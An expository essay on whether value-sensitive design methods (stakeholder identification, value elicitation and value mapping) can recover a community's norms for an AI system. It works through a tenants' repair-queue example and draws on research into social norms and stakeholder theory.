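# Finding a community's norms for an AI system: stakeholder identification, value elicitation and value mapping

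## The methods and the claim made for them

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is an approach to technology that takes account of human values throughout the design process, alongside ordinary engineering criteria such as efficiency and correctness. A value is something people hold important, especially in ethical matters, such as privacy, fairness or trust. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, began the approach in the 1990s with the psychologist Peter Kahn and, soon after, the computer scientist Alan Borning. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace its method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed human agency and responsible system design and called for empirical work on people's moral psychology. The name first appeared in print in 1996, and in 1999 Friedman, Kahn and Borning founded a laboratory for the approach at the University of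 Washington. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, described 14 methods, and the Value Sensitive Design Lab counts 22 in the 2026 edition of Friedman and Hendry's book.

A VSD team moves back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual investigations, the team works out whom the system affects, which values are at stake, and what a word like "trust" will mean in the project. In the empirical ones, it studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In the technical ones, it studies the technology itself, either to see how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value or to build one that supports the value better.

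*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) describes at length an early project that combined conceptual, technical and empirical work to study how web browsers handle cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The team began with the concept of informed consent, which it broke into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. It then assessed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria for the years 1995 to 1999. Some things had improved, but a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. So the team modified the Mozilla browser to show cookies in a sidebar as they arrived and to let the user manage each one on the spot. Trials with users then showed that people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them, a problem the original analysis had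 missed. The team therefore revised its concept of informed consent by adding a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

The researchers themselves, though, chose informed consent as their starting point. They took its criteria from existing literature, including the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of principles for research on human subjects. As background on what the public wanted, they used a poll in which 88% of users wanted websites to obtain their consent. The project's success depended on the quality of its design, and very little on an accurate account of the norms web users already held.

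Other projects lean much harder on what people say. For those, three steps matter:

1. Identify stakeholders: the team lists the people whom the system might affect, whether or not they ever use it, and gives reasons for including some groups and leaving out others.
2. Elicit values: the team gets those people to state or show what they value, for example in interviews, stories or reactions to a mock-up.
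3. Map values to requirements: the team turns the answers into named values, the values into norms, and the norms into requirements that an engineer can build to.

Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, carried out the whole sequence with 30 residents of Los Angeles County for a wildfire-risk app that had not yet been built, and they call the resulting requirements provisional. VSD depends less on the second step, value elicitation, than one might expect, because an analyst can also list the harms a system might do and infer the values from them, as Friedman and colleagues suggest in their survey. If the harm is an invasion of privacy, for example, the value is privacy. This may be good design practice, but it gives the analyst's view of what people value, possibly without anyone having asked them.

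### The tenants' repair queue

Suppose a tenants' association represents 400 households on one estate. More repair requests come in each week than the repair crew can handle, so the association commissions an AI tool to read and rank them. The members want the ranking to follow their own sense of who should go first. They have never written this down, but much of it seems obvious to them. A flat without heating in January comes before a dripping tap, and shouting at office staff should not move anyone up the queue. It is harder to say which of two flats should get the plumber first if neither has hot water, but one has a newborn and the other reported the fault four days earlier.

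The association hires a consultant. She lists the people the tool will affect: tenants who file requests, the crew who work from the list, and people such as the family under a neighbour's leaking bath, who may never file anything. She interviews 15 tenants. One tells her that you can't leave a baby in a cold flat, and several others say something similar. In her report, she turns this into a requirement to raise the priority of any heating fault in a household with a child under two, from October to March.

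The recovery claim is that she has found the tenants' norm, and that methods of this kind can generally produce a statement of norms that matches those the community already holds. The claim rests on four premises.

1. The community has norms that bear on the system.
2. The right people can be found.
3. Their answers report those norms.
4. Analysts can turn the answers into rules without changing them.

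All four premises have to hold, and each is open to doubt even on a friendly estate with a competent consultant. The tenants may have no shared view about newborns and waiting times, only 400 separate reactions that they have never had to reconcile. The 15 people she interviewed may be the ones who are at home on a weekday. VSD gives limited protection against this because it leaves the ranking of stakeholders to the researcher's discretion, as *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out. Tenants may also tell a stranger something more generous than what they expect of one another in practice. In 2003, Friedman and colleagues included the gap between what people say and what they do in their list of questions for empirical study. The fourth premise is doubtful because no tenant mentioned the age of two, or October. The consultant chose them because the tool needs a number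 and a month, and a different consultant might have chosen five years and November. There may also be values that no choice of numbers can capture. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), which discusses VSD for power plants, allows that a design process may not be able to translate every value into design characteristics.

Because the premises form a chain, moderate confidence in each gives rather low confidence in the whole. For illustration, someone who put 90% on the first premise, and 90% on each later one given those before it, would put about 66% on recovery (0.9⁴). Recovery also comes in degrees, so a weak premise can undermine the rule about newborns without affecting the rule about heating.

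A consultant who interviews 15 tenants and codes their answers will finish with a list of requirements whether or not the estate had a norm. A tidy set of rules is therefore almost no evidence for the first premise, and little evidence for the others.

### What the authors of the methods claim

VSD's founders promise much less than the recovery of a community's norms. Their motto is "progress, not perfection", and Paul Dourish still describes the approach that way in his endorsement on Penguin Random House's page for *Value Sensitive Design, Second Edition*. In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues present the methods as ways for designers to direct their attention and gain insight, and warn that "no simple algorithm or checklist will suffice". They add that using a method takes skill, and that an expert will probably do it differently from a novice. That variation is reasonable in a design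 aid, but it would be worrying if the methods were used to measure a community's norms.

Fidelity to the community was only ever part of the aim. In the abstract of a talk, Friedman (2002) held that the values VSD is concerned with have moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them, though how they play out varies between cultures. If the tenants agreed that subletting families should always wait longest, a designer who followed Friedman would have grounds to object, however accurate the finding. The methods reflect this. In value source analysis, for example, the team keeps separate accounts of the values the project explicitly supports, the designers' values and the stakeholders' values. The survey's example is a simulation for planning land use and transport. Its designers leaned towards the environment, but the project had committed to treating environmental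 and economic values even-handedly, so the team set up periodic design reviews to keep to that commitment.

So VSD can succeed by its own standards even if recovery fails. The stronger claim matters because people who use such methods often want to say that a system follows a particular community's norms, not just that its design improved.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, come closer to saying it. In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study that cites VSD among its forerunners, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States. Participants discussed sample exchanges with a chatbot, and the researchers coded the discussions into a set of rules for chatbots to follow. They describe their approach as a tool for "eliciting latent normative perspectives"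 directly from the groups. "Latent" suggests that the perspectives already existed and had yet to be drawn out, as premises 1 and 3 hold. Yet Bergman and colleagues also recommend group deliberation because it exposes people to other views and fosters learning and empathy. These two descriptions are somewhat in tension. Participants may come to see more clearly what they already thought, or they may form new opinions, and a transcript will not always show which happened.

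### Reliability, validity and legitimacy

Reliability, validity and legitimacy are easy to confuse, but any one can fail while the other two hold. Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how accurately the result measures what it is meant to measure, in this case the tenants' norms. Legitimacy is the standing of a person or procedure to decide, regardless of whether the result is accurate.

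Take reliability first. The association's general meeting votes to draw 15 households by lot, ask them about the newborn and the four-day wait, and adopt the majority's answer. Suppose that 220 of the 400 households would put the newborn first and 180 would keep to the order of reporting, and that the study is meant to find the larger camp. The 15 come out for the newborn. The result is true, and the members authorised the way of reaching it. But a random draw of 15 from an estate split 220 to 180 sides with the larger camp only about two times in three, and two separate draws would agree with each other about 55% of the time, hardly better than a pair of coin tosses. The tenants have the right answer and no good reason to trust it. (Specialists in measurement would add that an instrument this noisy has poor validity too, taken over many uses. The separation holds for the single result.)

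Suppose the elected committee, with a clear mandate, sends a form to all 400 households and gets all 400 back. The form offers three grounds for ranking repairs: date of report, danger, and cost of delay. Danger wins easily, and a repeat three months later gives nearly the same counts. Among themselves, however, the tenants take turns, so that whoever waited longest last time goes first this time, and the form didn't offer that option. Friedman and colleagues see a similar hazard in ready-made lists of values, which are incomplete at best and can favor some values over others that matter as much. Repeating the survey might never reveal the omission, because every repeat uses the same form, so agreement between repeats is little evidence that the results are correct.

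Validity can also fail after the association has its statement of norms and an engineer has built the tool. According to *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), there are currently no good methods for checking whether a finished design embeds the values its makers intended. The recovery claim covers only the statement of norms, so it could be true of the consultant's report even if the repair queue is wrong.

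A rule can be reliable and valid without being legitimate. Suppose the landlord's software contractor copies three years of messages from the tenants' group chat without asking anyone, and works out from them how the tenants think repairs should be handled. A colleague who reads the same messages independently arrives at the same rule, so it is reliable. The tenants are irritated when they eventually see it, but they agree that it is exactly what they think, so it is valid. By then the landlord has already switched it on, although nobody with the standing to adopt it has done so. A vote of the members might fix this, but more interviews would not.

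A vote would not settle whether the rule is good. Van de Poel notes that some people find it important to treat others differently by race, gender or age, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He concludes that designers who aim at moral values cannot accept stakeholders' values uncritically. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports a related criticism of VSD by the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, that asking stakeholders for their values does not separate what they want from what they should want. The four premises do not separate the two either. All four could be true of the rule that subletting families wait longest, and the consultant would then have recovered that rule faithfully, whether or not it is a good one.

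## What a community's norm is

The recovery claim rests on the assumption that the community has norms that bear on the system. Whether the community has them depends partly on what counts as a norm, and interviewers can easily elicit something that isn't one.

Suppose Sam has had no hot water for four days. The Reids upstairs lost theirs this morning, and they have a three-week-old baby. The plumber has time for one flat today. At least five different things bear on who should get the visit:

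1. A preference: Sam would like the plumber to come to him.
2. A value: Sam thinks it important to look after people who can't look after themselves, and not only where plumbing is concerned.
3. A personal moral judgement: Sam thinks it would be wrong to go ahead of a baby, and he would think so even if nobody else on the estate did.
4. A social norm: tenants give up their place to a household with a newborn. Sam has seen them do it, and he expects they would think badly of him if he didn't.
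5. A written rule: the tenants' handbook says the crew takes repairs in order of report, which puts Sam first.

If the consultant asks Sam who should go first and he says "the baby, obviously", she can't tell whether she has heard the second, third or fourth. She could learn more by asking what he would do if his neighbours stopped giving up their places. If he would then keep his own, he had been giving it up because of the norm, and his moral judgement was weaker than he suggested. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri suggests a similar exercise for someone who habitually tells the truth, which is to ask whether he would still do so in a world where people systematically lie.

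AI researchers often skip this step. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 papers on the social desirability of language technology's behaviour. It distinguishes values (broad goals that hold across situations) from norms (expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting) and from moral judgements of right and wrong. Many of the papers left the concept unspecified or confused it with the behaviour desired from the system. When annotators labelled what each paper aimed to align, they used "underspecified" most often. A large group of the papers used people's ratings of outputs, which, like Sam's wish for hot water, are closer to personal preferences than to a community's expectations.

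### Norms as expectations

On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists when enough people in a population meet four conditions. They know the rule and know that it applies to this kind of situation. They expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation). They believe enough others think they ought to follow it and may gossip or turn cold if they don't (a normative expectation). They prefer to follow the rule on condition that those expectations hold. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* describes the empirical expectation as a first-order belief about what people will do, and the normative expectation as a second-order belief about what people think ought to be done. "Enough" is vague, and the threshold may differ from person to person.

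Behaviour alone therefore doesn't establish a norm. Bicchieri's example is brushing one's teeth, which most people would do whatever their neighbours did. Personal moral beliefs don't establish one either. She describes a culture in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribery, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. A survey of personal moral beliefs there would be a poor guide to how people expect one another to behave.

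She offers this definition as a rational reconstruction, not a description of how people actually deliberate, so someone could reject it and still believe in norms. The definition also fits an AI system awkwardly, because her norms govern what members of a population do, and the repair tool is not a tenant. Nor have tenants had years of watching the tool to learn what to expect from it. The closest equivalent may be what they expected of the caretaker who used to make these decisions, or of each other when someone else's boiler was repaired first.

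### Paying people to predict each other

If norms depend on what people think others think, asking people for their own opinions is not enough. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber define a norm as a collective perception of how appropriate each possible action is. Respondents read about a choice and rate every option on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picks one option at random and pays a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. This gives respondents a reason to report what they expect the group to say, regardless of their own views. The scale has no neutral midpoint because respondents trying to match each other might have chosen it by default.

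Their 199 subjects read about someone dividing money with a stranger. In one version, the person starts with $10 and can give some to the stranger. In the other, both start with $5 and the person can give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions, but subjects rated them differently. They most often rated keeping $6 and leaving the stranger $4 "somewhat appropriate" when the person had given $4, and "somewhat inappropriate" when the person had taken $1.

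The method can also find that a group has no norm, which matters a great deal for the first premise. In the giving version, 83% rated an equal split very appropriate, while 43% rated giving away the whole $10 very appropriate and 26% rated it very inappropriate. At those rates, two respondents drawn at random would agree about 71% of the time on the equal split but only about 30% of the time on giving everything away. If everyone answered at random, they would agree 25% of the time. This is decent evidence that the group had no norm about extreme generosity, and the consultant's interviews could hardly have produced such a result.

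Self-interest doesn't seem to drive people's answers about norms. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected ratings separately from people acting as giver, recipient and disinterested third party, and the role made no real difference to the ratings. If that result carries over from a laboratory game to a housing estate, Sam and the Reids should report the same norm even though they want different things.

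Even a high rate of matching does not prove that a norm exists. As Krupka and Weber acknowledge, the method reveals a norm only if people generally agree about what is appropriate and rely on that agreement when they try to match. Tenants might all guess "order of report" only because that is the rule in the handbook. Matching also doesn't show that people follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense, since the whole estate could agree that a newborn ought to come first while expecting nobody to give up a place.

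### When private views and expectations come apart

Adding up what people privately value can give the wrong answer about a community's norm, even if everyone is honest. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Each attended a session of about 30 men from the same part of the city and, on average, knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low for their own session.

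Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figures. All the men could choose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those who had seen the figures, 32% signed their wives up, compared with 23% of those who had not. The figures may have changed some men's own opinions, which the researchers didn't ask about again. But the effect was the same size among men who had supported women working from the start, which suggests that most of the increase came from changed beliefs about what other men thought.

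Politeness to the researchers doesn't seem to explain the high private support either. In a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82% agreed with the statement when asked directly. Other respondents reported only how many items on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones, and their answers gave an estimate of 80% agreement. In the national sample, 92% underestimated the support.

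The average Riyadh man thought about 37% of the room did not support women working, when the true figure was 13%. He still thought most of the room supported it, so it would be too strong to say that the men perceived a norm against women working, but disapproval from a third of his neighbours may be enough to deter a man. Three to five months later, men who had never seen the figures guessed that only 44% of their neighbourhood would support women working.

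On the estate the gap could reverse the answer. Suppose 300 of the 400 households would privately let the newborn go first, but most of them believe that the others insist on order of report. Families with babies don't ask, and everyone takes their silence for agreement. An anonymous form would show 75% for the newborn, while the matching game would favour order of report. Both could be accurate, and the consultant would be wrong to present the first as the estate's norm. She should probably give the members both figures, though once they have seen them the norm may not last long. (Whether a tool should follow a norm that most people privately dislike is a further matter.)

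It is hard to say how often this happens. Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives misjudged support for it only slightly, while men who rarely discussed it misjudged support badly. Tenants often complain about repairs, so they may know each other's views on boilers fairly well, but they may know much less about each other's views on households that are behind on rent.

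The choice of question also affects which norms a survey finds. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a Saudi university and again found that support for women working outside the home was high and underestimated. But only 14% of the men and 23% of the women disagreed that family life suffers if the mother has a full-time job, and students guessed this low figure about right. A designer who used only the first question would learn that people underestimate support for women working, but would miss their reservation about mothers working full-time, which they know others share.

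### Which group is the community

A norm belongs to some population, and Dönmez and Falenska found that alignment papers frequently leave the population underdefined too. The choice of population can change what the same person reports as the norm. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied 155 students from 19 countries at an American business school. The students rated how appropriate different tips on a $10 lunch would be, once trying to match the ratings of another student at the university and once those of someone born in the same country. For the 42 students whose home countries had lower tipping norms than the United States, the tip rated most appropriate was about three percentage points higher when they were trying to match another student at the university.

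Both answers describe a real group, and travel guides broadly confirm the direction of the difference. The evidence was weaker for punctuality, the other custom in the study. The exact figures are also doubtful, since American-born students put the right tip at nearly 17%, while the guides, one of them from 1988, suggested about 12%. So the method seems better at showing that two groups differ than at giving the exact norm of either.

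People usually identify a community by a shared practice, place, identity or demographic label. Any of these can apply to people who don't see themselves as a group.

A shared practice can be enough to give a group a norm, even if its members have no sense of belonging. Few of the tenants who use the estate's laundry room on Saturdays know each other's names, and most would find it odd to be called a community. Yet they all wait ten minutes before moving someone else's wet clothes, and they expect the same in return.

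Living in the same place is a weaker sign that people share a norm. Households on six-month lets may share a staircase but move out before they learn what their neighbours expect of them. Living nearby helps mainly by bringing people into contact. In a study in Riyadh, men who knew more of the others in the room guessed their views more accurately, but most still underestimated their neighbours' support for women working outside the home.

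A test of shared identity would by definition exclude the laundry users, although they plainly have a norm. It can also include lifelong supporters of one football club, who may feel a strong bond but have no common view about repair queues.

Demographic labels are the easiest to recruit by, but they are the least safe basis for assuming that people share a norm. The study of tipping had 46 foreign-born students from 18 countries, where the customary tip ranged from nothing to 12%. An average for "the foreign-born" would not describe any group with a shared tipping custom. Country of birth worked better, presumably because people who grew up in the same country had mostly learned the same custom. The same doubt applies to the four marginalised groups in Bergman and colleagues' study of chatbot rules. Their members may well share experiences that matter for design, but showing that they share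 norms takes separate evidence.

The most important condition is that people have dealt with each other, or learned from the same people, enough to form expectations. The consultant could check this by having members of a group play the matching game with each other and then with outsiders. If the tenants of one block match each other no better than they match strangers across town, the block probably has no norm of its own.

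### Whether the norm exists before anyone asks

The estate has dealt with broken boilers for decades, but never with a tool that needs information about which tenants have a baby. The caretaker learned that from gossip. Suppose the consultant asks 15 tenants whether the tool may keep a register of births, and 12 say no. Their answers may reflect an existing norm, or her question may have helped to create one.

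On the discovery view, the objection already existed. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which people may notice only when something challenges them. Her truth-teller may never have considered what he would do among liars, but his answer can reveal what his honesty had depended on. Krupka and Weber's results give this view some support. Their respondents had presumably thought little about dividing $10 between strangers, but they still predicted each other's answers well for most options. That would be surprising if each had made up an answer on the spot.

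But Bicchieri also allows that dispositions can shift with a small change of context, and the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic base a rival view on similar findings. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a safe bet over a long shot and then put a higher price on the long shot. It is hard to explain both answers by a single preference. The general idea of *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a collection they edited, is that people often form a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question supplies. The tenants might likewise approve of moving the Reids up the queue and object to moving Sam down it, although the result is the same.

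Two other accounts, both drawing on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, support seeing construction as legitimate. *Values as Hypotheses* (JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, 2015) argues that values serve designers as hypotheses about what a situation calls for, to be tried out and revised, rather than as fixed things to identify and then apply. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) argues that values help people deal with morally problematic situations, and that a new technology can create situations that existing values handle badly. The register may have created such a situation, since nobody needed a view on birth records when the only record was the caretaker's memory.

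Construction describes the laundry room poorly, because people there kept to the ten-minute rule long before any researcher arrived. It is much more plausible for the register, and Bicchieri's definition helps to show why. A social norm exists only if people know that a rule covers this kind of situation and have expectations of one another about it. Each tenant could have a latent objection to the register, as the discovery view holds, but there would be no norm until they had some idea of each other's objections. Fifteen private interviews don't give them that, because the 15 tenants never hear each other. So the discovery view could be right that the tenants already had these attitudes but wrong that they already had a norm.

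A norm for the register could still be discovered if the register falls under one the tenants already have, such as not keeping notes on one's neighbours. This leads to a middle position, on which existing norms constrain new cases without settling them. Bicchieri reports a conjecture from psychology that people interpret a new situation by comparing it with ones they remember, and that the comparison brings a norm to mind. Tenants who agree on every existing norm could therefore still disagree about the register. One who thinks of the tool as a new caretaker may expect it to know about the baby, while another who thinks of it as the landlord's filing cabinet may be appalled that it does.

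Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe something similar in contract law. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Culture and law fill such gaps with implied terms. They propose that AI researchers work on systems that can use culture and law to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. This is only an analogy, but it favours the middle position. No sensible reading makes the buyer pay for rotten peas, so some answers are ruled out before anyone goes to court. Whether the seller must make up a lost crop next month may be open until someone decides, and an estate may have no judge to do so.

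On the discovery view, the consultant can literally "recover" the norm. It existed before the interviews, she can get it wrong, and two careful teams should reach the same answer. If the norm is constructed, "recover" is the wrong word, because she has helped the tenants form a view, and a second team that reaches a different answer has not necessarily made a mistake.

The middle position fits the evidence best. On this view, the consultant can recover only the limits that existing norms set, for instance that shouting at office staff doesn't get anyone a visit and that a flat without heating in January comes before a dripping tap. Within those limits, the members probably haven't yet decided about the register of births or the age at which a baby stops counting. She should mark these as choices for the members to make, because listing them as findings would imply that they had already been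 made.

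## Who counts as a stakeholder

The recovery claim also assumes that the consultant can find the right people to ask. VSD defines this group broadly, to include both direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects even though they don't interact with it.

Taken literally, the indirect half of this definition could cover everyone alive, as VSD researchers have noticed. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the same worry about AI systems that face the general public. In 2013, Friedman and colleagues narrowed the field to key stakeholders, people "who are or will be significantly implicated by the technology" (quoted in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*). That shortens the list, but someone still has to decide how large an effect counts as significant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language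 Models* (2026) says there is no formula for deciding which indirect stakeholders to prioritise. It suggests considering who has little voice in design decisions, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit in unintended ways. These are sensible prompts, but two careful designers could use them and still interview different people.

### Drawing up the list

*Methods*, a chapter for students of technology policy, explains how to do a stakeholder analysis. The team starts by brainstorming a list of stakeholders. In a larger project, the team also reads the press and online message boards, or does interviews and fieldwork. The list usually gets long, so the team cuts it to a few groups.

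The chapter's main example is an electronic health record that doctors and insurers can open but patients can't. The doctors and insurers are direct stakeholders and the patient is an indirect one, even though an error in the record could lead to the wrong treatment. The distinction is based on a person's contact with the system, regardless of how much they stand to lose. Two common kinds of indirect stakeholder are bystanders, such as a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture, and data subjects, such as drivers whose number plates a police camera records. The chapter also allows for nonhuman stakeholders, including salmon, killer whales and rivers.

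For the tenants' repair tool, a list might begin like this:

| Group | Contact with the tool | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who file requests | Direct | How long they wait |
| Repair crew | Direct (they work from the ranking) | Workload, and complaints on the doorstep |
| Office staff | Direct (they enter requests that come by phone) | Arguments about a ranking they didn't choose |
| Family under a neighbour's leaking bath | Indirect (bystanders) | Damage from a fault in someone else's flat |
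| Babies | Indirect (data subjects) | A warm flat, and a record of their birth |
| Subletting families | Indirect (the official tenant files for them) | Repairs that depend on someone else's message |
| Landlord | Indirect | Cost, and liability for dangerous faults |

*Methods* then has students vary the roles and the technology. A doctor who falls ill becomes a patient, and a plumber who lives on the estate belongs in two rows of the table. If the tool texted every flat its place in the queue, the subletting families would become direct stakeholders. Some people don't fit neatly into any row, such as a daughter who files requests for parents who speak no English. Another is a man who gave up reporting faults years ago because nobody came, and people brainstorming in the association's office could easily overlook him.

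Daisy Yoo developed a method called Stakeholder Tokens to make such omissions less likely. It turns the analysis into a playful, hands-on exercise that includes some role play, and aims to produce a more inclusive list and a better understanding of how the groups relate to each other. On the estate, someone playing a subletting family might realise that the family can't complain about a late repair without revealing that they live there. The role play can only help in this way if someone has already thought to include subletters.

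### A prison owner and an alien legislator

In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, the computing researcher Leah Ajmani and colleagues test VSD's definition on imaginary cases. Their cases all involve a system, T, that predicts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Judges use it to help decide sentences. Ajmani and colleagues attribute two premises to VSD:

1. A person is a stakeholder of T if and only if they interact with T or T affects them.
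2. Designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

A judge is the easy case. She will use T, so she is a stakeholder, so designers should value her perspective.

The owner of a for-profit prison is also a stakeholder under this definition, because T affects him. If T predicts too much reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and his income will rise. Designers should therefore value his perspective, like the judge's. Ajmani and colleagues find this conclusion absurd, given the harm and exploitation that have come from putting capital interests first in prisons. They don't expect any designer to invite him, but they object that the definition gives designers no reason to leave him out.

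The definition may also be too narrow. A legislator will never use T, and it is debatable whether T affects her. It could affect her if voters punished her for supporting a bad system, but not if she holds her seat for life. She might stand trial herself one day, but so might anyone, and counting that possibility would make a corrupt legislator more of a stakeholder than an honest one.

To avoid this dispute, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy for them. It lives light years away, is indifferent to what happens on Earth and cannot be affected by it, but will answer any policy question. Because it neither interacts with T nor is affected by it, it is not a stakeholder, and by the second premise designers should not value its perspective. Yet many people would think an elected lawmaker should have a say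 about a sentencing tool. VSD's definition cannot account for this view because it is based only on interaction and effect, not on legitimacy.

The alien would count as a stakeholder under an older definition. When R. Edward Freeman brought the stakeholder idea into business strategy in 1984, the wide version covered people who can affect an organisation's purpose as well as people it affects. The alien would qualify because it could ban T. But a prison owner who lobbies for harsher sentences would also qualify, even if T made no difference to his income. No definition based only on who affects whom seems likely to include the alien and exclude the owner.

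### Two repairs

Ajmani and colleagues base one of their proposed repairs on a 1997 paper by the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood. They sorted stakeholders by legitimacy, power and urgency, at least one of which every stakeholder has, and called the priority that managers give to competing claims "salience". A researcher rushing to finish a paper about T has only urgency, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood compared such people to mosquitoes buzzing in the ears. A tenant with a baby in a cold flat has an urgent and legitimate claim but little power, so she may need someone to press it for her.

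A prison owner with good lobbyists has power, so he would also be on this list. Salience is probably a better guide to whom managers will listen to than to whom they should. Ajmani and colleagues therefore base their test on legitimacy alone, using a definition from Robert Phillips. A person is a legitimate stakeholder if and only if the system (strictly, whoever builds or runs it) has a moral or contractual obligation to them, and designers should value only legitimate stakeholders' perspectives. On their account, the prison owner is not a legitimate stakeholder, because T owes him only the basic rights it owes everyone and he isn't a paying client. The alien is a legitimate stakeholder because the people elected it to make policy.

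The argument about the alien establishes only that the alien has authority over T, but the test is about what T's makers owe the alien. To close this gap, Ajmani and colleagues would have to add that the makers of a system owe a hearing to anyone with legitimate authority over it. That premise is plausible, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on it.

The argument about the prison owner is valid, but it assumes its crucial step, that T has no obligation to him. Someone who thought that courts owe fair treatment to the firms they depend on could assume the opposite and reach the opposite conclusion. The owner would also count as a stakeholder under the test if he paid for T's development, because he would then have a contract. The repair was meant to separate moral obligations from financial ones, so this result is awkward.

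The same difficulty comes up on the estate with the subletting families. They have no tenancy agreement with the landlord, so their legitimacy as stakeholders depends on whether anyone has a moral obligation to them, and the tenants may disagree about that. If the consultant uses the legitimacy test to decide whether to interview the families, she has to settle the moral question before she hears from them. The test therefore assumes the answer it should supply. It still has some value, because to exclude the families she must write down that nobody owes them anything, and other people can then object. Ajmani and colleagues make a similar claim, that the test provides a vocabulary for evaluating a designer's choice, and that is better than an unexplained list.

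The other repair keeps VSD's definition and adds a principle from critical race theory that researchers must put the perspectives of systemically marginalised people first. Suppose T is about to influence the sentence of a man from a minority racial group who has a previous conviction. He is a stakeholder because T affects him, and his perspective takes priority over the prison owner's because his group is marginalised in this setting. Most readers would probably accept this result, and the designer has openly stated the moral theory behind it.

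However, the priority only ranks stakeholders. On the stated premises, designers should still value the prison owner's perspective, and the alien is still not a stakeholder. The priority also does not help designers choose between marginalised groups, for example when a disabled tenant needs the lift and a subletting family needs a boiler.

Searching hardest for marginalised people should improve the consultant's list, because a committee is especially likely to forget them. Giving their answers extra weight is riskier if the aim is to recover the community's norms. If subletters were 5% of households and she let them count for half of the result, her report might be fairer, but it would no longer describe what the estate as a whole expects. She could avoid this by reporting the subletters' norms separately.

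### Being affected and having a say

Ajmani and colleagues attribute two premises to VSD, and the one about valuing perspectives is the weaker. If a system affects someone, they have an interest in how it works, but it doesn't follow that designers should give weight to their opinions. Boat noise harms killer whales, and *Methods* counts them as indirect stakeholders, but designers can't interview them, or the babies on the estate. Designers can still protect the interests of both, even when there is no perspective to value.

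The prison owner is the reverse case, since he has plenty of opinions. Designers might learn something from them, such as how many empty cells he needs to fill, and then give them no weight. "Valuing" a perspective could mean listening to it, weighing it against others or acting on it, and the conclusion about the owner is absurd only if it means weighing or acting. A defender of VSD could therefore keep the broad definition and say only that designers should consider what T does to each stakeholder. Listing the owner would then be harmless, and perhaps useful as a warning.

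Ajmani and colleagues can reasonably reply that value sensitive design (VSD) treats understanding stakeholders' motivations, values and goals as an essential first step. In practice, being listed as a stakeholder may well lead to an interview. But then the problem is using one list for several purposes.

To support the recovery claim, the consultant needs a different list from the one either repair would produce. A social norm rests on members' expectations of each other, so the list should include people who have those expectations. The landlord isn't party to the tenants' custom about newborns, despite having a lot at stake. A woman who moved off the estate last month could describe the custom well, even though she no longer has anything at stake. The crew may also be good witnesses, because they have spent years watching tenants give up their places.

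The consultant should probably keep separate lists of the people the tool could harm, the people whose expectations make up the norm, and the people entitled to approve the rules. Many tenants will be on all three. Stakeholder analysis is mainly a way to compile the list of people at risk of harm. If she treats that list as a sample of the community, she will mix outsiders' views into the norm. (Which members of a large group to interview, and how to reach people once she knows about them, are separate problems.)

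### How complete are the lists?

Directly testing whether a stakeholder list is complete requires a full list to compare it with, which usually doesn't exist. Soo Ling Lim tried to reconstruct one for a finished project at University College London that combined several access systems, including the library's and the fitness centre's, on one card. According to the blog Shape of Code, the project had more than 60 stakeholders and 30,000 users, and the card had been in use for two years when the study began. Lim used project documents and interviews with the people involved to build a reference list of 85 people.

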